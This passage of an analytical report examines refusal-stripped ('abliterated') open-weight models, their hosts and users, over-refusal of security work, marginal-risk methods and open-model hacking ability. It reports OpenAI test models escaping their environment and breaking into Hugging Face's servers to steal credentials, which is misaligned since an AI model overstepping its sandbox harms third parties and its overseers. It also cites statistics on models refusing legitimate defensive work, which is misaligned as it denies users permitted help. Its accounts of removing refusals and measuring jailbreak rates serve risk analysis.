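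Customers who want safeguards can buy a separate control layer and write their own rules for it. A rule can look for forbidden terms, require at least one term from a permitted list, remove personal data, or check for content categories taken from OpenAI's moderation system. When a rule applies, the layer can block, rewrite or summarise the message, or refer it to someone, according to the company's *Policy Gateway* documentation. Customers can test a rule before enforcing it.

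These rules are much cruder than the classifiers on Fable 5. A word list misses rephrased requests and can block harmless messages that contain a listed word. The moderation categories include harassment, hate, sexual content, child safety and a general "illicit" category, but they don't separate routine security work from high-risk hacking. A bank could use the layer to keep its staff or chatbot within limits, but a criminal customer would not buy it.

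Price makes it less likely that small customers will add safeguards. In May 2026, the company's *Pricing* page listed unrestricted access from $20 a month and plans with the control layer from $600 to $6,000. Every plan works out at $3 per million tokens, so large customers pay no higher rate for the layer. But the cheapest plan with the layer costs 30 times as much as the cheapest without it, which is a lot for an individual developer who wants basic filters.

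### Logging, prohibited uses and identity checks

Abliteration.ai promises that prompts and answers are "processed transiently and never stored by default". It does keep billing records and each request's token count, time and any error codes, according to *Zero Retention* (2026). Customers with the control layer also get a record of which rules applied and when, without the text of the conversation.

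This has a legitimate use, because a company that pays for a security test may not want details of its weaknesses stored on an AI provider's computers. But a host that discards every conversation can't look back for attacks spread over many requests, as Anthropic can with the traffic it stores. In *Trust Center* (2026), abliteration.ai lists anomaly detection and limits on how fast customers can send requests, and says the limits protect against "abuse and runaway costs". These measures can reveal unusual volumes of traffic, but not what a customer has been asking for. If police investigated a crime, abliteration.ai might be able to show who had paid and when they used the service, but probably not what the model told the customer.

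A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they can't generate images or video. The company has evidently decided that some harms justify a compulsory block, but it treats hacking differently because it regards offensive security work as a selling point.

*Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), an unsigned article on a small website, reports that the company also has no general requirement that customers prove their identity. The company reportedly considers identity checks a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and warns that access barriers could shut out smaller providers.

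The first argument has some force, since a passport doesn't show what someone intends to do. But trusted access can also establish whether someone works for a security company and has permission to test a system, and it makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. Paying by card leaves some trace of a customer's identity, but the free preview doesn't require a card. The preview covers only about 500 tokens, enough for a short exchange but not for sustained work.

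Some services don't even require an account. Unbottled.ai, whose home page is titled *Uncensored AI Chat*, offers 128 models, 15 of them uncensored or abliterated, and gives visitors a small free allowance to start. It advertises "No signup. You set the filter" and promises that nobody reads the chats. A service that doesn't identify its visitors has no reliable way to keep out children, and anyone it blocks can easily return.

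### What outsiders know about the hosted models

Abliteration.ai says that its edit changes only refusal and leaves GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding ability intact. It cites high scores on coding and security tests from its own benchmark results. But how much ability a model loses depends on how carefully the model is edited, and customers can't judge that from a low refusal rate.

Anthropic's researchers used abliteration and other techniques to make their own modified version of GLM-5.3, which they then tested. According to Wright, the company reported in September 2026 that almost all of the model's refusals had disappeared, and that state and non-state actors would probably use models like it to cause real harm. The test shows that GLM-5.3's refusals are easy to remove, which makes the host's claim to have removed them believable, but it doesn't show how well the host's version works. Anthropic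 competes with open-weight developers, but its finding about refusals is consistent with the results of researchers who have no such commercial interest.

### A market with interchangeable hosts

When abliteration.ai launched its GLM-5.3 model, the investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a "grey market" of companies selling jailbroken versions of the same models. Within about two months, several independent providers were selling modified versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and another company had started connecting customers to those providers.

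AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* gives customers one connection to all of these providers. Customers can choose a provider by price or let the router pick, and if one provider fails, the router sends the request to another. Mainstream AI services use the same arrangement to avoid interruptions. With modified models, an application may also keep working after one host shuts down or bans it, without any changes by its developer.

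Unbottled.ai encourages growth differently, by paying people a 10% commission, with no time limit, on everything spent by customers they refer. Both businesses depend on modified models that other people make and host, and neither needs the skill to modify a model itself.

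## Who uses permissive models, and for what

A model running on a private machine leaves no usage record that outsiders can see, so nobody knows how many people use modified models or what share of them mean harm. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

Each source of evidence on who uses permissive models, and for what, has gaps. Download counts show interest in a model but not what people do with it, and automated systems that fetch the same files every day can inflate them. Applications show what their developers intended, though not how many people use them. Posts on criminal forums reveal what some offenders want, but people there also boast, advertise and cheat each other. A leak can expose real requests, but only those sent to the hacked service. Interviews can explain a person's motives but not how common they are. Inference providers can measure their own traffic, which excludes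 everyone who runs a model at home.

WYSU collected a few anecdotes. Several X users said they had made pornography with abliterated models. On a cybercrime forum, one member wanted to bypass a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. It is unclear whether the first member used it.

### How researchers found 11,598 models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest attempts to trace models without safeguards to the people who use them. Hugging Face hosted over 700,000 language models, too many to test, so the researchers inferred which ones lacked safeguards from the models and datasets used to make them. A model fine-tuned on a collection of harmful answers probably refuses few requests, even if its page doesn't mention this, and a compressed copy usually behaves like its original.

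The researchers gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "lewd", then mapped which models and datasets each one came from. They labelled 1,218 models as having safeguards and 1,218 as lacking them, along with 171 datasets. They trained a neural network on these examples to label the rest, using each model's description and those of its relatives. The network classed 11,598 models as lacking safeguards.

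The network correctly labelled about 99% of the example models held back from training. But the example labels came largely from publishers' descriptions, so this score mostly measures how well the network reproduces publishers' claims.

The researchers also tested 106 models by giving each one 55 harmful requests. They drew 12 models at random from each of four groups (fine-tuned, abliterated, merged and compressed) and added the models these derived from. Eighty-four of the 106 counted as lacking safeguards, and the researchers concluded that this classification was right in every case. Those 84 answered 69% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, while the other 22 did so for 23%.

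This check is weaker than it sounds. Only 48 of the 84 models were drawn at random, and the rest were apparently parent models. Compressed copies make up three-quarters of the 11,598 models but only a quarter (12) of the random draw. Even with all 12 labeled correctly, as many as a fifth of all the compressed copies could still be mislabeled.

### What the download figures include

Lin and colleagues highlight 25 models with more than a million downloads each. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has nearly 20 million. It is an unmodified general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation mechanisms. The study counts every model without proper safeguards, including those that never had any.

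The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Seven general-purpose models from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 73 million of these, or 40%. Developers commonly build their own models from such models, and researchers use them in experiments, so most of the seven's downloads probably had nothing to do with a lack of refusals. Without the seven, the average falls to about 9,200. The typical model had even fewer downloads, since only 8% of all the models had more than 10,000.

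### What the applications and forums show

The researchers then looked for services and programs that run on these models. The categories in the table overlap because one application can offer several things.

| Where they looked | How they searched | Number found | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Seven directories of AI tools, two of them for sexual chatbots | 52 applications | Sexual role-play (37), uncensored chat (15), hacking help or malicious code (10), sexual stories (8) |
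| GitHub | Names of the models | 229 applications | Mostly benign programs for private machines; sexual role-play (11), sexual stories (3) |
| Three underground forums | Names of the models | 32 listings | Mainly sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking help |

Sexual role-play dominates the sample of websites partly because of where the researchers looked. They included everything listed in two directories of sexual chatbots and searched the other five directories for terms such as "uncensored". They could also identify the underlying models for only 65 of 188 promising applications.

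Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and sexual stories as malicious services, alongside hacking. By that standard, 43 of the 52 websites are malicious. But only ten offer hacking help or malicious code, so at least 33 count as malicious solely because of sexual content. Some of that content involves children, while much of the rest may be lawful fiction for adults.

The researchers judged 14 of the 229 GitHub applications (6%) malicious. All 14 are for role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler, and none is a dedicated hacking tool. The later 10a Labs study, which used different criteria, put the malicious share at 25%.

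One sexual role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, according to figures from its chat community. Subscriptions cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and 183 accounts had mentioned paying since September 2023. That count is a minimum, and the total number of customers is unknown.

Of the 32 forum listings, 20 promoted applications such as WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced members taught newcomers to build their own substitutes from free models. A criminal who builds one doesn't have to trust a seller or leave a customer record. The search could find only posts that named a model, and the posts don't show how many readers followed the advice.

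### What passes through an inference provider

OpenRouter passes requests to more than 300 models run by over 60 inference providers, so its traffic shows how people use many of them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of that traffic. From May to November 2025, role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models, and programming made up 15–20%. Across all models, programming passed 50% of tokens by late 2025, and most of the spending on it went to Anthropic's closed models.

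The classifier labelled nearly 60% of role-play tokens as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers and 15.4% as adult content. These shares combine open-weight and closed models. If they also hold for open-weight models alone, adult content makes up about 8% of open-weight traffic. The true share could well be higher, because the classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and would miss a game that turned sexual later.

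The classifier also labelled only about 0.25% of requests, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices, so people with something to hide are probably under-represented. Token counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model for a given purpose, because a role-play application often resends much of the story with each new message.

Most of this open-weight traffic went to well-known developers' model families, led by DeepSeek's, so it provides little evidence about modified models. Role-play and casual chat often made up over two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract role-players partly because they have fewer content filters. But closed models handled 42% of role-play in late 2025, down from about 70% in May, so they also provide much of what role-players want.

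Open-weight use has since grown quickly. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open-weight models passed half of all OpenRouter usage in 2026 as developers moved easier tasks to cheaper models. It puts their share in mid-2025 at about 2%, but OpenRouter's own study found that it averaged 13% over the year to November 2025 and neared 30% in some weeks. The 2026 figures aren't broken down by task, but if price is driving most of the growth, role-play may now be a smaller part of open-weight traffic than in 2025.

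### Lawful reasons to want fewer refusals

A crime novelist may need a convincing threat or a murderer's point of view, and a model that interrupts the writing with warnings is poorly suited to this work. Many adults also want sexual fiction, which is lawful in many countries when the characters are adults. Lin and colleagues found that 3,446 of the 11,598 models had pages that mentioned sexual role-play and 2,369 had pages that mentioned sexual stories, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity.

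Another 390 mentioned medical advice or anatomy, and 237 mentioned self-harm or mental health. The researchers list both topics among the models' "malicious functionalities", although a nurse, a student or a worried relative could have good reason to ask about either. A model that answers such questions freely could also harm someone in crisis.

Some people mainly want privacy. They may not want a company to store their questions about an illness, their sexuality or their politics, even if its model would answer them. They need a model that runs on their own machine, but it does not need to have its refusals removed, so an unmodified open-weight model is usually enough.

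Safety researchers use modified models to study what happens without refusals. Lin and colleagues turned the harmful answers from their tests into a benchmark for other researchers. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU that models without safeguards can also help catch offenders. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, suggested that police could use them to simulate attacks.

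### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Security teams have the best-documented complaint about refusals. In July 2026, these became an urgent problem for Hugging Face itself.

From July 9 to 13, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and moved through several groups of its servers. OpenAI (2026) later traced the attack to its closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which it had been testing on a set of hacking tasks. The models had escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's database. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

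Hugging Face detected the intrusion through monitoring that uses language models to sort alerts. Investigators then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done. They first sent the log to leading closed models, but it was full of real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

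Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported from the company's fuller account that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Fable usually falls back to an Opus model, but that probably would not have solved the problem, since Opus refused much of the work too.

The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. No attack data or credentials left its systems, an advantage a closed model could not have offered even if it had not refused the requests.

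The company named the developer's own release of GLM-5.2, not a modified version. Its experience is therefore good evidence that open weights and less restrictive safeguards are useful, but not that removing refusals is. The company has not published a side-by-side comparison of how well the models did the work they accepted.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own statement. It said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model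 ready on their own machines before an attack.

OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Enrolling in such a programme earlier might have prevented some of the refusals. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, doubts that defenders should depend on such access. He wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that their fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

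### Andrew Ng's security review

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, describes a less urgent case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team wanted to check OpenWorker, its open-source agent, for security flaws. The team first used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through their makers' coding tools, but one stopped early and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, running in OpenWorker.

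Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But a request doesn't prove whose code it is. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same files with the same request. Refusing would have done little to stop that attacker, though, because Ng's team got what it needed from models that anyone can download.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng supports refusing clearly criminal requests and requests for detailed instructions on harming oneself or others. Otherwise he would rather hold people responsible for how they use a model, as they would be with a hammer. That approach works best when someone can identify the user, which is hard when the model runs on a private machine.

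### How often models refuse legitimate work

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security requests. They used 2,390 such requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%.

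The models refused the most important work most often, including 43.8% of requests to secure systems against attack and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. They refused no requests to analyse logs. That task later caused trouble at Hugging Face, probably because the logs there were full of live attack code. In the competition, the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

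Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, against 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statements from the requests that had them, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who also make them. A model that accepted every claim of permission would be easy to fool, which is a reason for trusted access.

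These rates probably don't apply to current models, and they include vague answers as well as outright refusals. But Claburn (2026) reports similar complaints from Fable 5 customers in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. One researcher quoted in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* complained that even a request for a code review triggered the safeguards. Another, Suiche of the security start-up Tolmo, thought it better to start strict and relax the rules over time.

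Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all customers. Someone who analyses malware every day will probably get far more refusals than someone who drafts emails, and has more reason to look for another model.

Better rules could reduce this friction. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that broad topic bans restrict defenders too much. They propose judging each request by its technical content. The potential harm, based on how much the request would help an attack and how risky that attack is, would be weighed against the request's value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. This avoids relying on users' claims about themselves, but some requests would still be equally useful to attackers and defenders.

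### How much demand refusals create

None of these studies measured how many people switch to permissive models because a guarded one refused legitimate work. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals but did not track what the students did next. Hugging Face and Ng's team did switch, and Ng says several security officers have told him of the same frustration, but these are a few cases from people who already favoured open models.

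Judging by the wider usage data, refusals of professional work seem to explain only a small part of the demand for open-weight models. Role-play was the largest use in 2025, and price seems to have driven most of the growth since. Refusals probably matter much more for modified models, since their main selling point is that they don't refuse requests. Much of the visible demand for modified models is for sexual content, which many guarded services restrict as a deliberate policy.

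Less strict safeguards and trusted access could therefore win back some security teams, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes for security and biomedical work don't help writers of sexual fiction. The release of the less restrictive Fable 5.2 offers a chance to measure the effect of looser safeguards. If refusals were driving security work to permissive models, those models' share of the work should fall after November 2026, unless lower prices keep customers there.

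## How to measure what a permissive model adds

Someone who writes a phishing email with a modified model might otherwise have copied a template from the web, talked a guarded model into helping, or given up. The modified model contributes differently to the crime in each case, and a count of users or applications can't distinguish the three cases.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out the standard way to estimate what a permissive model adds. It adapts threat modelling, which security teams use to work out who might attack a computer system and how, to open-weight models.

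### The six steps

1. Identify the threat. Analysts name one kind of misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and how they would go about it. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, since finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk. People committed fraud and broke into computers long before anyone published a model's weights.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal. A spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.
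4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences. A model that repeats what Wikipedia already says about a pathogen adds very little.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new tools that the same models make possible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

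Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no criminals who had succeeded with an open-weight model. But they made this judgement in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, so the conclusion needs new evidence.

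They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without consent, where they found the marginal risk was already considerable. Open-weight image models could depict a specific person, ran on ordinary computers and left defenders with few good options. Assessing the risks of open models all together would have hidden this difference.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none was enough to show that open-weight models had increased the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which the developer of the GLM models co-wrote, reports that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline.

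The method's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing a model and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Putting a number on it

Uplift, in its simplest form, is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = chance of success with the permissive model − chance of success with the best alternative

The chance of success here is the chance that a person attempting a crime succeeds. This is usually lower than the chance that the model gives a correct answer, because the person still has to understand the answer, act on it and avoid getting caught.

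Stating the result in percentage points is safer than stating it as a ratio, because "three times as likely" could describe a rise from one in a million to three in a million, or from 20% to 60%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses percentage points in its example of a limit on how far a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

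The expected number of extra successes is the uplift multiplied by the number of people who would try. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of fraud with a newly released permissive model and 12% succeed.

| What people would use instead | Chance of success without the new model | Uplift | Extra successes among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 7 points | 70 |
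| A guarded model, including its occasional failures | 7% | 5 points | 50 |
| A permissive model already in circulation | 11% | 1 point | 10 |

The new model is the same in every row. Depending on the baseline, it adds 70 crimes or 10.

### Compared with no AI

Risk modellers often start with the first baseline, crime without AI, to measure everything that AI has added. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use historical rates, incident reports and expert advice to estimate each step of a crime without language models, and then estimate how much the models change it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to separate scenarios, such as phishing and ransomware attacks on small companies, because the same model may help one kind of attacker far more than another.

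This baseline gets harder to measure every year, because recent crime figures include crimes committed with AI, and older figures come from a time when defences and criminals were different.

### Compared with a guarded model

A guarded model can sometimes help a wrongdoer. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating closed models as inherently safe, and recommend examining how well their safeguards work.

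In the invented example, the guarded model is the more capable of the two. It gives useful help to one fraudster in ten, whose chance of success rises to 25%. The other nine fall back on their own methods and succeed 5% of the time:

(0.1 × 25%) + (0.9 × 5%) = 7%

If the safeguards failed for 35% of fraudsters instead of 10%, the chance would be 12%, and the permissive model would add nothing. A strong model with safeguards that often fail can be as useful to criminals as a weaker model without safeguards.

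Real failure rates seem to be much lower than 35%, at least per attempt. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran sustained automated tests on three Claude models. Fable 5 gave a harmful answer in 2.72% of attempts, Opus 4.8 in 5.76% and Fable 5.1 in 8.19%. These figures don't directly show what share of criminals get help, since people can try again and operators can ban them. AI judges decided which answers were harmful, and those answers wouldn't necessarily be useful to a criminal.

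### Compared with permissive models already in circulation

OpenAI made this comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, scored about the same. Compared with those models, the release added little. But the best models on the test, including open-weight ones, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the contribution could look large compared with what a novice could do without AI.

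The argument that a permissive model adds little risk because a similar model is already available depends on three conditions, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Wrongdoers must know about the existing model and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models must not be more useful together than either is alone. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

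The fraud example shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people know about the older permissive model, and the other 600 would have used a guarded one. If publicity leads all 1,000 to the new model, it raises the success rate by 1 percentage point for the 400 and 5 percentage points for the 600. That is 4 + 30 = 34 extra successes, instead of 10.

The difficulty of switching to an alternative matters most when assessing commercial hosts. When abliteration.ai sells access to its modified GLM-5.3, customers who have the hardware to run the model themselves gain only convenience, but customers with only a laptop gain a model they couldn't otherwise use. Evaluators who check only whether the weights are available will miss what the host adds for customers without the hardware.

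A new model can also change how many people try. If an easier tool raised the number of fraudsters from 1,000 to 1,500 and their success rate from 11% to 12%, the number of frauds would rise from 110 to 180, even though the uplift for each person is only 1 percentage point. Estimates of uplift usually hold the number of people fixed, because researchers have little idea how many would be tempted.

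### When every step looks small

Critics object most strongly to using existing models as a baseline. If developers compare each release only with the last one, each increase in risk can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and an especially bad policy for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them if the total risk turns out to be too high.

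Suppose the new model in the fraud example is the fifth in a series, and each developer considers an increase of up to 2 points acceptable. These figures are invented too.

| Release | Chance of success | Added since the previous release | Added compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 8% | 2 points | 3 points |
| Third | 9% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fourth | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
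| Fifth | 12% | 1 point | 7 points |

Every release passes. But out of 1,000 attempts, the number of successful frauds has gone from 50 to 120.

A developer can also stay under a limit on the risk added by each step by taking smaller steps more often. The essay *marginal risk is bs* makes this point and adds that the effect grows with the number of developers, since ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month together raise it by about 10%. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this process "risk creep". One reckless developer can also shift the baseline for everyone else.

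The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they used a fixed baseline or one that includes the riskiest models already available.

But a fixed baseline can count harm that would have happened without the model. By this measure, the fifth release added 70 frauds. If the developer had kept that model private, though, the same people could have used the fourth release, and only 10 of those frauds would have been prevented. The last column adds up to 21 points of added risk across the five releases, but the real increase was 7, which is the sum of the steps in the column before it.

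The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed baseline also puts careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignore it, and that it attributes to AI any change in crime that has other causes. Even *marginal risk is bs* concedes in a footnote that when several developers could each cause the same disaster, one more developer adds less than its full share of the risk.

That reply is sound for a single decision, because the difference between releasing and withholding a particular model measures what that decision changes. The fixed baseline is better for judging whether the total increase is tolerable. Suppose regulators had capped the total increase at 5 points. The fourth release would have broken the cap, although it added only 2 points, and regulators could have enforced the cap only before that model's weights were public. By the fifth release, most of the damage was beyond anyone's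 control.

A similar problem arises in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company can truthfully argue that its precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold them all liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

Other industries also compare new systems with what already exists, but their rules are stricter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art, which allows no increase in risk. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those already available. US aviation also has an absolute limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight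 hours, which applies regardless of competitors' safety records. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model well enough to enforce a limit like that.

### How companies choose a baseline

The choice also affects guarded models, because a company can cite permissive ones to justify loosening its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues report that by October 2025, at least six companies' safety policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to establish that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

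*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for letting such comparisons justify a deployment.

Anthropic used to compare a model's risk without safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline, and had promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It gave up that promise in 2026, in the third version of its safety policy, explaining that the overall risk depends on several developers and is therefore a collective action problem. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the London research organisation GovAI, favours honesty about such constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

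The new policy does include regular risk reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are meant to disclose a model's absolute risk even where its marginal risk is small. Publishing both figures would at least let outsiders see the total risk grow, though it would not stop the growth. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

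### From an answer to a harm

All these calculations need real probabilities in place of invented ones. A model contributes to a crime only if it answers the request, the answer is right, the person can use it, and the attempt gets past any defences. No common kind of evidence covers all four conditions.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance tests | Whether the model answers harmful requests | Whether the answers are right, whether people could use them and whether defences would hold |
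| Capability benchmarks | Whether the model can do set tasks | Whether it would agree to a harmful version, whether people could use the result and whether defences would hold |
| Trials with people | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Whether real offenders would behave the same way, and usually the last steps before harm |
| Incident records | Attacks and harms that came to light | Whether the model made the difference, and how many attempts failed or went unnoticed |

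Compliance tests measure willingness and benchmarks measure ability, the two parts of the earlier formula, and either is misleading without the other. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* therefore calls for testing models both with and without safeguards. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards matters more. Tse and colleagues also recommend testing what a skilled team could get the model to do with additional training, since one such team can share its version with everyone else.

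Benchmark scores also need a point of comparison. "Better than experts" means little if the experts were few, hurried or from the wrong field. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue for more rigour in these comparisons in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*.

Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers give one group a model and the other an alternative, often a search engine, and compare how well the groups do. The result measures uplift only relative to that alternative, so a trial against web search can't show what a new model adds beyond what an older permissive one already provides.

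Small effects are also hard to detect. In the fraud example, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 12%, and about 16,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting the rise from 11% to 12%. A trial with a few dozen participants that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends a larger sample whenever the margin of error reaches the unacceptable level of uplift.

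Incident records document harm that really happened, but they rarely show what the offender would have done without the model. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that these records also lack a denominator. Ten recorded crimes among a thousand users would be a much higher rate than ten among ten million.

The numerator, the number of reported incidents, is also unreliable for permissive models because so little of their use is monitored. Guarded models may therefore appear in more incident reports than permissive ones even if criminals use guarded models less.

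## Evidence on cyberattacks

The evidence on how well open-weight models can hack is much stronger than the evidence on how criminals have used them. Hacking is the kind of misuse where ability is easiest to measure, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Records of real attacks are much less informative, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

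### The lag behind closed models

In July 2026, AISI published its first analysis of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 require roughly one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task.

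AISI matched each model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February, so it lagged by four months. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, "The Last Ones", was much longer. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking.

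AISI's overall estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI puts less weight on the long attack because it has only a few simulated networks. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, either because the next step was beyond its hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

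The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run V4-Pro on about 45 targets for the price of running Opus 4.5 on one. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices.

AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also warned against extrapolating the lag. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and nobody knew how soon an open-weight model would match them.

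### What GLM-5.2 refused

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reached a similar estimate. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged the model's hacking ability to be about equal to that of Opus 4.6 and well below that of the strongest closed models.

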